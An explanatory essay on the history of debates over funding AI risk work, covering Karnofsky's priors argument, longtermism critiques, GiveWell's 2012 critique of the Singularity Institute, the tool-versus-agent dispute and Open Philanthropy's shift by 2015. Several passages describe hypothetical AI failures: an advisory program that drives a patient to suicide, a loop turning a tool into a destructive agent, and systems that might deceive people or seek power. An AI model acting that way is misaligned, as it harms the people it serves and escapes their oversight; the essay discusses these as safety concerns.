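Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed in the comments that rough estimates need correcting but denied that a normal curve suits cases like the mugging. Carl Shulman offered vaccines in poor countries as a historical counterexample, since they save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal curve gives a result four standard deviations above the median a chance of one in tens of thousands, and one at seven a chance of one in hundreds of billions. Shulman also argued that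 treating extreme results as so unlikely leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a long future, then some past work, such as tracking asteroids, was immensely valuable for its cost. If no charity can be that valuable, humanity must be doomed.

A distribution with a thicker tail changes the answer. Suppose that one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind does a hundred times as much good but is a thousand times rarer, so before looking at any evidence, a donor should discount the bigger claim by a further factor of ten. Good evidence can overcome that discount, whereas almost nothing could overcome the one in Karnofsky's example.

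Estimates for ordinary health charities also depend on the prior. David Barry, another commenter, took an estimate of $100 per life for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. He calculated that a typical charity of this kind saves a life for about $4,500 if the cost per life varies ten-thousandfold across the middle 95% of them, and for $260 if it varies only tenfold. Barry thought the choice of prior was the real disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which relied more on published estimates.

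Karnofsky accepted that his model was a simplification but saw no better one that led to a different conclusion. For him the crucial question was whether large effects become rarer faster than they become larger. If they don't, the distribution's tails are very thick, and the mugger's argument works again because ever larger threats carry ever more weight. Thin tails, however, rule out successes that have actually happened. Settling where the truth lies between these extremes would require data on how much good the world's most effective actions do, which neither side had.

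Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed more than the mathematics made it seem. Karnofsky said that his correction ruled out only those existential risk charities that had no strong argument for their impact beyond the size of the stakes. Yudkowsky could accept that, but they still disagreed about whether the Singularity Institute had such an argument, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained why he thought it did not.

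### Strong longtermism and its critics

The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave the argument about the future a more careful form in his 2013 doctoral thesis. He argued that our actions matter most for how they shape humanity's path over the coming millions and billions of years. He did not think this depended on creating a life being as good as saving one. The argument also covered harms short of extinction, such as a flawed AI that left the future permanently 1% worse.

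In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended "strong longtermism", the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do the most, or nearly the most, for the far future. One of their examples was early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids.

Some critics share most of the movement's values. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* agrees that existential risk is important and that future people matter, and it accepts Bayesian reasoning and judging actions by their consequences. So a donor can reject strong longtermism and still give to AI safety.

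The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attacks the calculation itself. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries, and surviving this century does not ensure that. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20% for this century's existential risk fairly typical. If the risk is 10% in every century, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is about 1 in 38,000. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about ten centuries, including this one. With a billion people in each, that is 10¹⁰ lives rather than 10¹⁶. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore save an expected hundred lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation.

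The objection is awkward for many supporters, who argue that the work is urgent because the world is very dangerous. If the world stays that dangerous, there is not much future to save. They usually reply that the danger is temporary. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so, and could reach safety if it survived this period. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after the present one, the expected future would be about a million centuries long, and Bostrom's tiny reduction would be worth around ten million lives. Some supporters add that a well-designed superintelligent AI could protect humanity from later dangers, which would make AI safety unlike work on asteroids or disease. But this reply assumes that the risk will drop from one in ten to one in a million, based on a forecast about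 a technology that nobody has built. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a drop.

Counting large numbers of future people can also raise the value of ordinary charity. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total amount of existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to matter more than the lives themselves. Shulman suggested that if vaccinating African children improves humanity's chances of survival even slightly, a vast future also multiplies the value of vaccines. He thought vaccination might be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at existential risk, but probably not 10²⁰ times less. Karnofsky made a related point about "flow-through effects", the ways helping one person leads to help for others. Donors who count the far future still have to ask which kind of work changes it more per dollar, and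 the number of future people doesn't affect that comparison.

### The case without astronomical numbers

Many supporters now leave the distant future out of the argument. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* begins by suggesting that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, since it can then still solve its other problems. Alexander, reviewing *The Precipice* on Slate Star Codex, found its sixty pages on why extinction would be bad somewhat excessive, because he thought most people already agreed.

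Even counting only people alive today, AI safety spending could save as many lives per dollar as a proven charity. A billion dollars spent on bed nets saves about 180,000 lives at GiveWell's current estimate of $5,500 each. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 44,000. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades, the spending would have to reduce that risk by only one part in 4,400. If the chance is 1%, the reduction would have to be one part in 440. If it is one in a million, even eliminating the risk would not save enough lives, and the spending could be justified only by counting future generations. The required reductions should be somewhat larger than these, since nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

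Beckstead made a similar calculation after an email discussion with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had written that counting extinction as about five times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive led him to most of the same conclusions as Bostrom's huge numbers. Beckstead had expected a multiplier that small to make refuges, shelters where some people could outlast a disaster, look like an obvious waste of money. In a later comment under the published emails, he tried the fivefold multiplier with ten billion people, a 1% risk of doom and a $1 billion refuge that removed a thousandth of that risk. The refuge would cost $2,000 for the equivalent of one life saved. He doubted that real refuges would work so well, but he withdrew his claim that the smaller multiplier ruled them out.

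The case for AI safety without the far future rests on two estimates, the probability of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive and the share of that risk that more money would remove. Bostrom warned that estimates of existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment", and the second number here is even harder to estimate because it also depends on who receives the money. Someone might guess that a billion dollars would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, more than forty times the reduction needed to match nets. But Karnofsky's correction also applies here, and a sceptical donor could reasonably discount such a very rough guess by a factor of more than forty. Since this case leaves out the far future, a donor can't make up for a weak estimate by adding more future people, and the charity has to show that its work is likely to help.

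## Why did GiveWell decline to recommend the Singularity Institute?

By June 2010, several readers had asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky gave a first answer that month in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He had only read two blogs and spoken to its president, Michael Vassar, so he planned to learn more and said he might change his mind in either direction.

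In the comments, he wrote that supporters' arguments for existential risk charities in general would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world and whoever was doing the work. He thought a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of money, but none of the many proposals he had discussed had convinced him that it would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works do. He also preferred projects with some visible result in the short or medium term.

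### "Hold" or "sell"

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and others at the institute. Because they had no immediate plans for extra money, he concluded that they weren't yet asking GiveWell to send them new donors. He still wondered what to tell existing donors, and borrowed two terms from investing to describe the options. "Hold" meant that they should keep giving but nobody else should start, and "sell" meant that nobody should give.

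He agreed with the institute that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one, if built first, would do an astronomical amount of good. He suspected that the institute's work would not help bring this about, but he gave that intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research. Instead he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and those he knew personally disagreed with it for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, but few of them endorsed the mission or the staff's ability to carry it out.

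Karnofsky wanted to see the institute achieve something that many people had tried and few had managed. If its staff had rare insights into AI, he reasoned, they should be able to produce a better speech recogniser or translation program along the way. This would bring in money and test the team's ability by something other than its own opinion. The staff answered that knowledge useful for building AI could help somebody else build an unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky doubted that this danger outweighed the benefits. The staff's caution was consistent with their beliefs, but it also left donors unable to tell whether the institute was hiding valuable discoveries or had made none.

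The interview ended without a choice between "hold" and "sell". The staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had become a donor when he found none. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

### The argument with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on May 10, 2011, with Dario Amodei on the call, and then argued by email until late June. In the exchange, which they agreed to make public (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the chance that humanity would die in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who can't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Karnofsky thought the institute's research was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied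 that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off.

In the emails, Karnofsky described a general AI that worked like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would display a plan that the user could change or ignore. He sketched the program in a few lines of code. It predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome by what the user wants, selects the best action and, in the last line, reports it.

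Tallinn answered that anyone could make this program act on its own by adding a simple loop that kept asking it for the best next step and carried that step out. His example was a loop that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy, and he called the program "enormously dangerous" even without it, since it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. But he bet that developers would not let a powerful AI act freely in the world, because they would know it was unsafe. He thought a greedy owner would more likely ask it to design a superweapon.

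Tallinn objected that Karnofsky was relying on too many conditions. The first general AI would have to be of the Google Maps kind, it would have to make its predictions without harmful side effects, and it would have to be impossible to use it to build an AI that acts. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence. Karnofsky said this was close enough to his position, though not exactly it. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would make the institute's work obsolete before any general AI existed. For example, a program that could only do philosophy, but did it better than any human, might quickly redo everything the institute had done.

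LessWrong readers discussed the exchange under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011). One commenter, who was then helping the institute, said existential risk groups would have to publish strategic plans and make a clearer case if they wanted evaluators to rate them. Another found strong points on both sides and wrote, "I have some updating to do, but I don't know in which direction."

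In January 2012 Karnofsky told a reader of GiveWell's blog that he still held all three views from his 2010 post. He added that people from the institute had since implied that they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted only on LessWrong because he expected everyone interested to see it there. After GiveWell Labs opened, he could no longer say that the institute was outside GiveWell's scope. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own. The people he thanked for comments on a draft included Amodei, Nick Beckstead, Cari Tuna, and Alexander Kruel and Jonah Sinick, who had both criticised the institute in 2010.

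Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, also read the draft. He replied that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet answered by the institute in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this as a significant point in the institute's favour and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. By September Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published long replies, and the official response came to fewer than 14,000 words.

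### Would a Friendly AI be safe?

In his first objection, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had succeeded, as far as anyone could tell. Its staff had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and given it a "utility function", a formula that scores possible states of the world. They believed the formula fit what humans want, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked their argument. If the staff then switched the machine on and let it reshape the world, Karnofsky thought the chance of a disaster would be over 90%.

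He saw several ways for this to go wrong. The programmers might choose values with terrible unforeseen consequences, or choose good values and translate them badly into mathematics. Even with the right formula, the AI might misunderstand the world, and the mistake might not show until the AI had already made major changes. Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Complicated plans usually fail unless people can try them out and correct them. This plan could not be tried out first, and by the institute's own account even a small error would probably lead to catastrophe.

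Muehlhauser was glad that Karnofsky considered Friendly AI so difficult, and suggested more ways it could fail. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what all those capable people would miss. He argued that what humans want is complicated, but not infinitely so. He also denied ever treating proof as a guarantee. He said that a proof that an AI's goals would stay stable while it rewrote its own code would give the project a chance, whereas working without any proofs guaranteed doom.

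Both men were guessing, and nobody has built such a machine to test their guesses. AI companies work more as Karnofsky recommended, releasing a system, finding its faults in use and trying to correct them in the next one. This has worked well enough for survivable mistakes, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the first system too powerful to correct would behave.

The objection alone also did not show that the institute did harm. If someone was going to build a very powerful AI anyway, a method that failed nine times in ten would be better than one that always failed. Muehlhauser similarly said that the first objection depended on the second, in which Karnofsky offered a safer alternative.

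### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which acts on its own conclusions. Google Maps plans routes far better than he does. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can ask for another or ignore it. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to bring anything about in the world.

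Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first use their data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then presents the calculation to a person, including the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky therefore expected a general AI to run as a tool by default, like nearly all existing software. He thought it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. If people still wanted a Friendly agent, the tool could help them design one and test its goals before they let it act.

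Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility and had simply assumed that an advanced AI would pursue goals. He argued that by encouraging people to build agents, the institute was promoting a more dangerous method than ordinary software development. He thought that if its work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk, but that it was far more likely to have no effect.

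He had heard three arguments for why tools would not be enough:

1. A general AI would probably arise by rewriting its own code, which would make it an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop.
2. The AI would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide.
3. Somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory of Friendliness. The world would need security measures to stop such people, and more theory would not help.

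Yudkowsky answered that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into mathematics. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and no computer could check every possible plan for curing a disease. The program would need a method for finding promising plans, and that method would influence which ones it found. It would also have to understand what the user wants, predict what each plan would do and explain its choice. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Similarly, if a program recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might have to trust the recommendation without being able to follow the full reasoning.

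Rewarding the program for good explanations could cause a new problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will soon die and nothing can prevent it. In despair, the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A reader of the Tallinn exchange had made the same point more generally. A program that predicts the effects of each answer it could give, and chooses the answer with the best effects, is already an agent, even though it only gives answers.

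Karnofsky's tool avoids this in part, because it scores the user's possible actions rather than its own words. But it must still choose how to present a plan, so some part of it has to rank one presentation above another. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need the same kind of experts as an agent, people who could tell from the mathematics how the system would affect things humans value. The institute existed to employ such people, so its work would not be wasted even if Karnofsky was right about tools.

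The two also disagreed about whether people could understand a powerful tool's reasoning. Karnofsky said that developers had often solved this problem in ordinary software such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied that the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting which films its customers would like blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to find out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations. The problem has since become much worse with large language models, which consist of billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. Researchers can explain only some of what goes on inside them.

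Yudkowsky didn't accept that most software gives advice, either. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares too fast for anyone to approve each order. Programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in a better Google Maps. Karnofsky had used the same example in 2011 to argue the opposite, writing that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Self-driving cars were hard to build, but several companies now run taxis without drivers.

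Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, later made a more direct argument about incentives. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes him as saying that tools will be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents that act and learn from the results. One obvious drawback of a tool is that somebody has to read and approve each suggestion. Muehlhauser had added in 2012 that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be.

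Commenters on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) tried to score these forecasts when ChatGPT was a few months old. ChatGPT was much more like Karnofsky's tool than the institute's agent, since it wrote answers that people could use or throw away. One commenter gave Karnofsky credit for "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" but thought Branwen's prediction was winning, because developers were trying to turn these systems into agents as fast as possible.

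Since then, AI companies have begun selling agents that write software and operate computers for hours with little supervision. Many of these agents work much as Tallinn described in 2011, with a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out. Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could start out as a tool, but he was wrong to expect caution to keep it one, because agents were worth more money and developers sold them without being very confident that they were safe.

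The institute's picture of an agent was wrong in a different way, because nobody wrote down a formula for the goals of these systems. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of human writing and then rewarded them for good answers and completed tasks. In 2023, a commenter compared this with a story Nate Soares of MIRI had told about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. The broom is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The commenter thought a robot controlled by a language model would simply fill the cauldron and stop, since it had learned what people mean by such requests, but still considered it possible that more capable systems would deceive people or seek power. The institute had expected even ordinary instructions to be very hard to convey, but this has turned out to be much easier.

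### Was the scenario too specific?

Karnofsky thought the institute's story required many things to be true together, the same complaint Tallinn had made about Karnofsky's own. A machine would have to become more intelligent than people in every relevant way in one sudden jump. Its makers would have to give it a goal, and a theory from 2012 would have to be useful to them. He expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another, and thought these programs might have changed the world beyond recognition by the time a general AI was possible.

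He also suggested that "intelligent" and "Friendly" might turn out to mean nearly the same thing in practice. He argued that the programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was, so a successful AI might be Friendly more or less automatically. Karnofsky put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection*, a LessWrong thread, a reader replied that Siri does only a few jobs, so its makers can easily check that it gives the answers they want, but that the makers of a general AI would have to get every part of human values right.

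Muehlhauser said that the case for the institute required assuming much less than Karnofsky supposed. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that research can improve the odds that they will, and that this research should start now because it may take a long time. He said none of this required a sudden jump in what machines can do. He admitted that the misunderstanding was natural, since the organisation called itself the Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time arguing that the change would be rapid.

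Karnofsky accepted that his objections were weaker against this broader mission, but thought it required a better organisation. Donors could compare the institute with rivals and check its progress if its only task were to work out how to design a provably safe utility function. They would have much less to check if it aimed to reduce the risk from AI in general and spent its time building a community, so they would need great confidence in the staff. This was a good answer, because Muehlhauser had made the forecast more believable by making it vaguer, which also made it harder to know what a donation would buy.

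Later events favour each side on different points. Karnofsky expected specialised programs to arrive first in most fields, but they did not, and today a single model can write computer code, translate and discuss philosophy. However, AI has not suddenly become superhuman at everything, and developers make little use of the theory that the institute was working on in 2012. Still, researchers now study whether an AI's goals fit what people want, in a field usually called "alignment", and the leading AI companies employ people to work on it. So Karnofsky's 90% looks reasonable as a judgement of the institute's theory, but the distinction he based it on looks wrong.

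The institute's supporters have also gained some credit for expecting rapid progress. In an EA Forum discussion, *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter who had once considered AI "a nothingburger" conceded that the AI safety community had been right about its trajectory, but wrote that whether the community had reduced the danger was a different debate. Timing was never the main dispute in GiveWell's evaluation. In 2011, Tallinn put the chance of general AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and Karnofsky told him this didn't sound unreasonable.

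### Was it the right organisation?

For a charity that distributes nets, GiveWell could rely on other people's studies of nets. The institute was trying to do something that nobody had done before, so Karnofsky had to judge the people. He worried that this would seem personal, but thought the staff would rather hear what he really believed. Some of his criticisms repeated what he had told them in 2011:

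- The institute existed partly to warn people about AI, so its failure to make a clear case was evidence about its competence. Karnofsky had read most of what it had published and found no clear answer to his objections.
- Few impressive people had endorsed its specific views. Even Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil seemed from their talks to disagree with them, since Thiel wanted faster innovation and Kurzweil looked to transparency and strong institutions for safety.
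- The staff had not set themselves tests that they could clearly fail. Their published goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers.
- They appeared to believe that they were more rational than other people, without good evidence. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning but did not think they proved that their author reasoned well, just as good essays on basketball don't prove that someone can play.
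- They spent most of their time on things other than Friendly AI. They wrote posts for LessWrong and taught rationality, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books.

The 2009 theft added to his doubts. He thought the staff's belief in their own superior rationality was especially harmful because it gave them an excuse to ignore criticism. If other people rejected their arguments, the staff could blame those people's poor reasoning instead of revising the arguments. But he also thought many of the people involved sincerely wanted to help the world, and he had a good impression of the new leadership.

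Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, although the leading AI textbook now discussed its ideas. He defended the time spent building a community, saying that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that until recently the institute had been unable to find either. He disputed that wealth and prizes were a good measure of rationality as cognitive scientists understand it. But he conceded that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the leaders had run the organisation badly.

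He was blunter in a comment under the critique. The institute had gone eleven years without a proper donor database, a strategic plan or good bookkeeping, and he wrote that all of these were "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Many LessWrong readers who supported the institute welcomed the criticism. One called it "excellent" in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* and gave each objection its own thread so that none would get lost. The institute's reply had a more mixed reception. A sceptic summarised it as "yes we are bad but we will improve". A supporter who had read the reply said that it is an extraordinary claim to be exceptionally good at using money to reduce the risk of extinction, and that being almost the only group trying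 was not much evidence for it.

Another reader said a friend, an accounting student, would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that he was interviewing bookkeepers to get the books ready for an audit, and that donors could earmark gifts to pay for it.

### Should donors have withheld their money?

Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. He thought it had too much funding for what it had achieved, though he did not insist that it should have none. He still considered reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause for donors, and GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. Donors who cared only about this cause could put their gifts into a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for better organisations, much as Sinick had suggested in 2010. Meanwhile, the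 institute would have a reason to improve.

Muehlhauser replied that the charity administering such a fund would not be obliged to spend it as the donors wished. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had supporters, staff and experience, and he said he needed money to continue the reforms. But when a supporter claimed that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding, Muehlhauser had answered that for many of them money "wasn't the barrier", which weakened his argument that further reforms depended on it. His case for funding research was stronger, since the institute could not hire mathematicians without money.

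A reader asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors followed his advice. This was the weak point of his advice, because money in a fund prevents nothing until somebody finds a use for it. But Karnofsky wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asked for donations, not just with other groups working on AI. A donor who didn't already believe existential risk mattered most could give to a charity with better evidence and lose nothing by waiting.

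### What the institute changed by 2013

Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky's critique appeared, so the critique did not prompt all of them. The institute had already started publishing monthly updates and a strategic plan. It was also helping to set up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach people to reason better, which left the institute's own staff freer to concentrate on AI.

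The Singularity Institute began to hold research workshops, and one in November 2012 led to work by Paul Christiano on how a mathematical system could assign probabilities to statements about itself. The institute had been renamed MIRI by October 2013, when Karnofsky met its staff to discuss their plans. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser also said that the staff were organising workshops, testing different kinds of outreach and learning to apply for grants. They were now spending far more of their time on the research that donors thought they were paying for. Outside mathematicians could check the results for errors, although a correct theorem might still do nothing to make AI safer.

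## What changed the sceptical funders' minds by 2016?

In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He had changed his mind about the danger from AI, about the effective altruists who worried about it, and about whether a project can do much good when nobody can test its results along the way. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a much longer companion document, gave the details. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its leaders' judgement, so he thought they should explain publicly when that judgement changed.

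### What Karnofsky had believed

Karnofsky first heard about the danger in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and saw no particular reason why it would be friendly. But hardly any experts endorsed the Singularity Institute, and he assumed they had a strong argument against it that they weren't bothering to make. The distinction between tools and agents in his 2012 critique was his best guess at that argument.

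He had similar doubts about the people. He enjoyed talking to early effective altruists such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, and liked their habit of spelling out their reasons and arguing hard. But they had achieved little that impressed him, and some were difficult to work with. When he tried their arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He suspected that his liking for the effective altruists was a weakness, since they talked the way he did.

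Both doubts came from Karnofsky's belief that good ideas arise mostly from "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. A restaurant finds out within weeks whether customers like a new dish, but a charity trying to prevent a disaster decades away may never find out whether its plan was any good.

Karnofsky softened this belief after reading history. GiveWell Labs had looked through a hundred claimed philanthropic successes, and he found them more numerous and impressive than he had expected, although many involved little feedback. He was also struck by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned from simple principles to positions that shocked his contemporaries, such as the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky then checked how often famous scientists had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer cases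 than he expected. But people who reason their way to nonsense seldom become famous, so this check would have missed most of them.

His opinion of effective altruists rose for several reasons. Between 2013 and 2015 Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and several that ranked highest, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, were already popular in the movement. He took this as a sign that the movement was good at spotting causes. The test was not fully independent, because a fair number of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to the movement. He had also once hoped to become more like people with obvious achievements, but came to think they were often too busy to consider these questions carefully.

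Karnofsky said he had misread the experts' silence, but he did not think he had been stubborn, illogical or afraid of associating with low-status people. He remembered his views changing gradually as he saw new evidence, though he admitted he had no good way to check this. He also said that readers who still held his old views were not necessarily unreasonable, and that people with little time to study the question could well defend giving to GiveWell's top charities instead.

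### The conversations of 2013 and 2014

Two published conversations show what Karnofsky thought before he changed his mind. He arranged the first, in October 2013, because he, Dario Amodei and the Stanford computer science student Jacob Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI had a bad strategy. At the start of Open Philanthropy's transcript, he admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

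MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements, approved by everyone at the meeting. Yudkowsky described an AI that is supposed to make people happy but measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. They also thought it would not be too hard to look inside a question-answering AI and see what it was doing, whereas Yudkowsky expected such programs to be opaque at first. Karnofsky wanted to leave many of the hardest problems until better tool-like AI could help solve them, but Yudkowsky feared there might be no time left by then.

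Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it would be relatively easy to get people to support AI safety and do something useful about it, but Yudkowsky said it would be hard.

In January 2014 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser again, this time to discuss existential risk in general. He said he preferred the term "global catastrophic risks", meaning events that do unprecedented damage across the world, whether or not they threaten extinction. According to Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he thought it too speculative to say which disasters could kill everyone. Living standards had been rising quickly only since the Industrial Revolution, for reasons nobody fully understood, so any disaster that interrupted the rise might end it for good. He found that possibility about as frightening as extinction.

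Karnofsky drew a pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with a large area for catastrophe and a thin slice for extinction. Yudkowsky accepted both charts but objected to treating the two kinds of risk alike. He said that if all that matters is whether humanity ever settles the galaxy, an event with a 90% chance of preventing it is ninety times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but thought all these probabilities were low and very uncertain. Muehlhauser complained that GiveWell had so far studied the catastrophes that mattered least for the far future.

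Karnofsky also doubted that a future with vastly more people would be vastly more valuable. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted the dirt, which stood for suffering today, cleaned off, but he wasn't sure that making the painting larger would keep adding value. And when two views of the world seemed about equally plausible, he preferred to give them closer to equal weight rather than favour one only because its supporters claimed to save more lives.

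Karnofsky still thought general AI was "overwhelmingly likely" to turn out well if people built it. He compared economic progress to a giant wave that people should push forward, and said MIRI was worried about one fish in the wave. Yet when Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has", referring to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), which includes highlights he selected, he called existential risks "a great opportunity" with far too little funding. So he was ready to spend money on catastrophic risks before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but he did not yet think AI should come first among them.

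Until then, Yudkowsky had known Karnofsky's views mostly from the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. When someone there asked about existential risk, Karnofsky answered that astronomical stakes can become an excuse for not evaluating charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Yudkowsky said he had been "rather shocked" by the remark but now understood it better. The Summit does not seem to have changed Karnofsky's mind, and he does not mention it in his 2016 account.

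Karnofsky had long associated MIRI's cause with arguments from tiny probabilities, but the January conversation changed his mind on that one point. Yudkowsky told him that he put the probability of danger from AI above 50% and had asked at least one supporter to stop using such arguments. Karnofsky later cited the conversation as a reason for believing that key people at MIRI did not depend on them.

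### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Karnofsky had moved to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues either had no interest in the dangers MIRI described or feared seeming unserious if they discussed them. Few seemed to have a definite reason for dismissing the dangers. In January 2014 his staff began a brief investigation and spoke to a few researchers. By June he guessed that researchers were neglecting the problem without good reason, and he hoped to make it a priority if he was right.

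*Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that getting a machine's goals to match human values was a problem. Karnofsky read some of the criticism but did not find it compelling. None of the researchers used his own argument about tools and agents, which made him doubt that it explained their earlier silence. He gathered from friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

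The staff paused their investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was organising a conference on the subject. Steinhardt, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2013, attended the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for Open Philanthropy, with a staff member, Howie Lempel. Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", largely because of the open letter that followed it. The letter and reports from attendees convinced Karnofsky that the experts had no strong unspoken argument against worrying about AI, though he acknowledged that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority among the global catastrophic risks.

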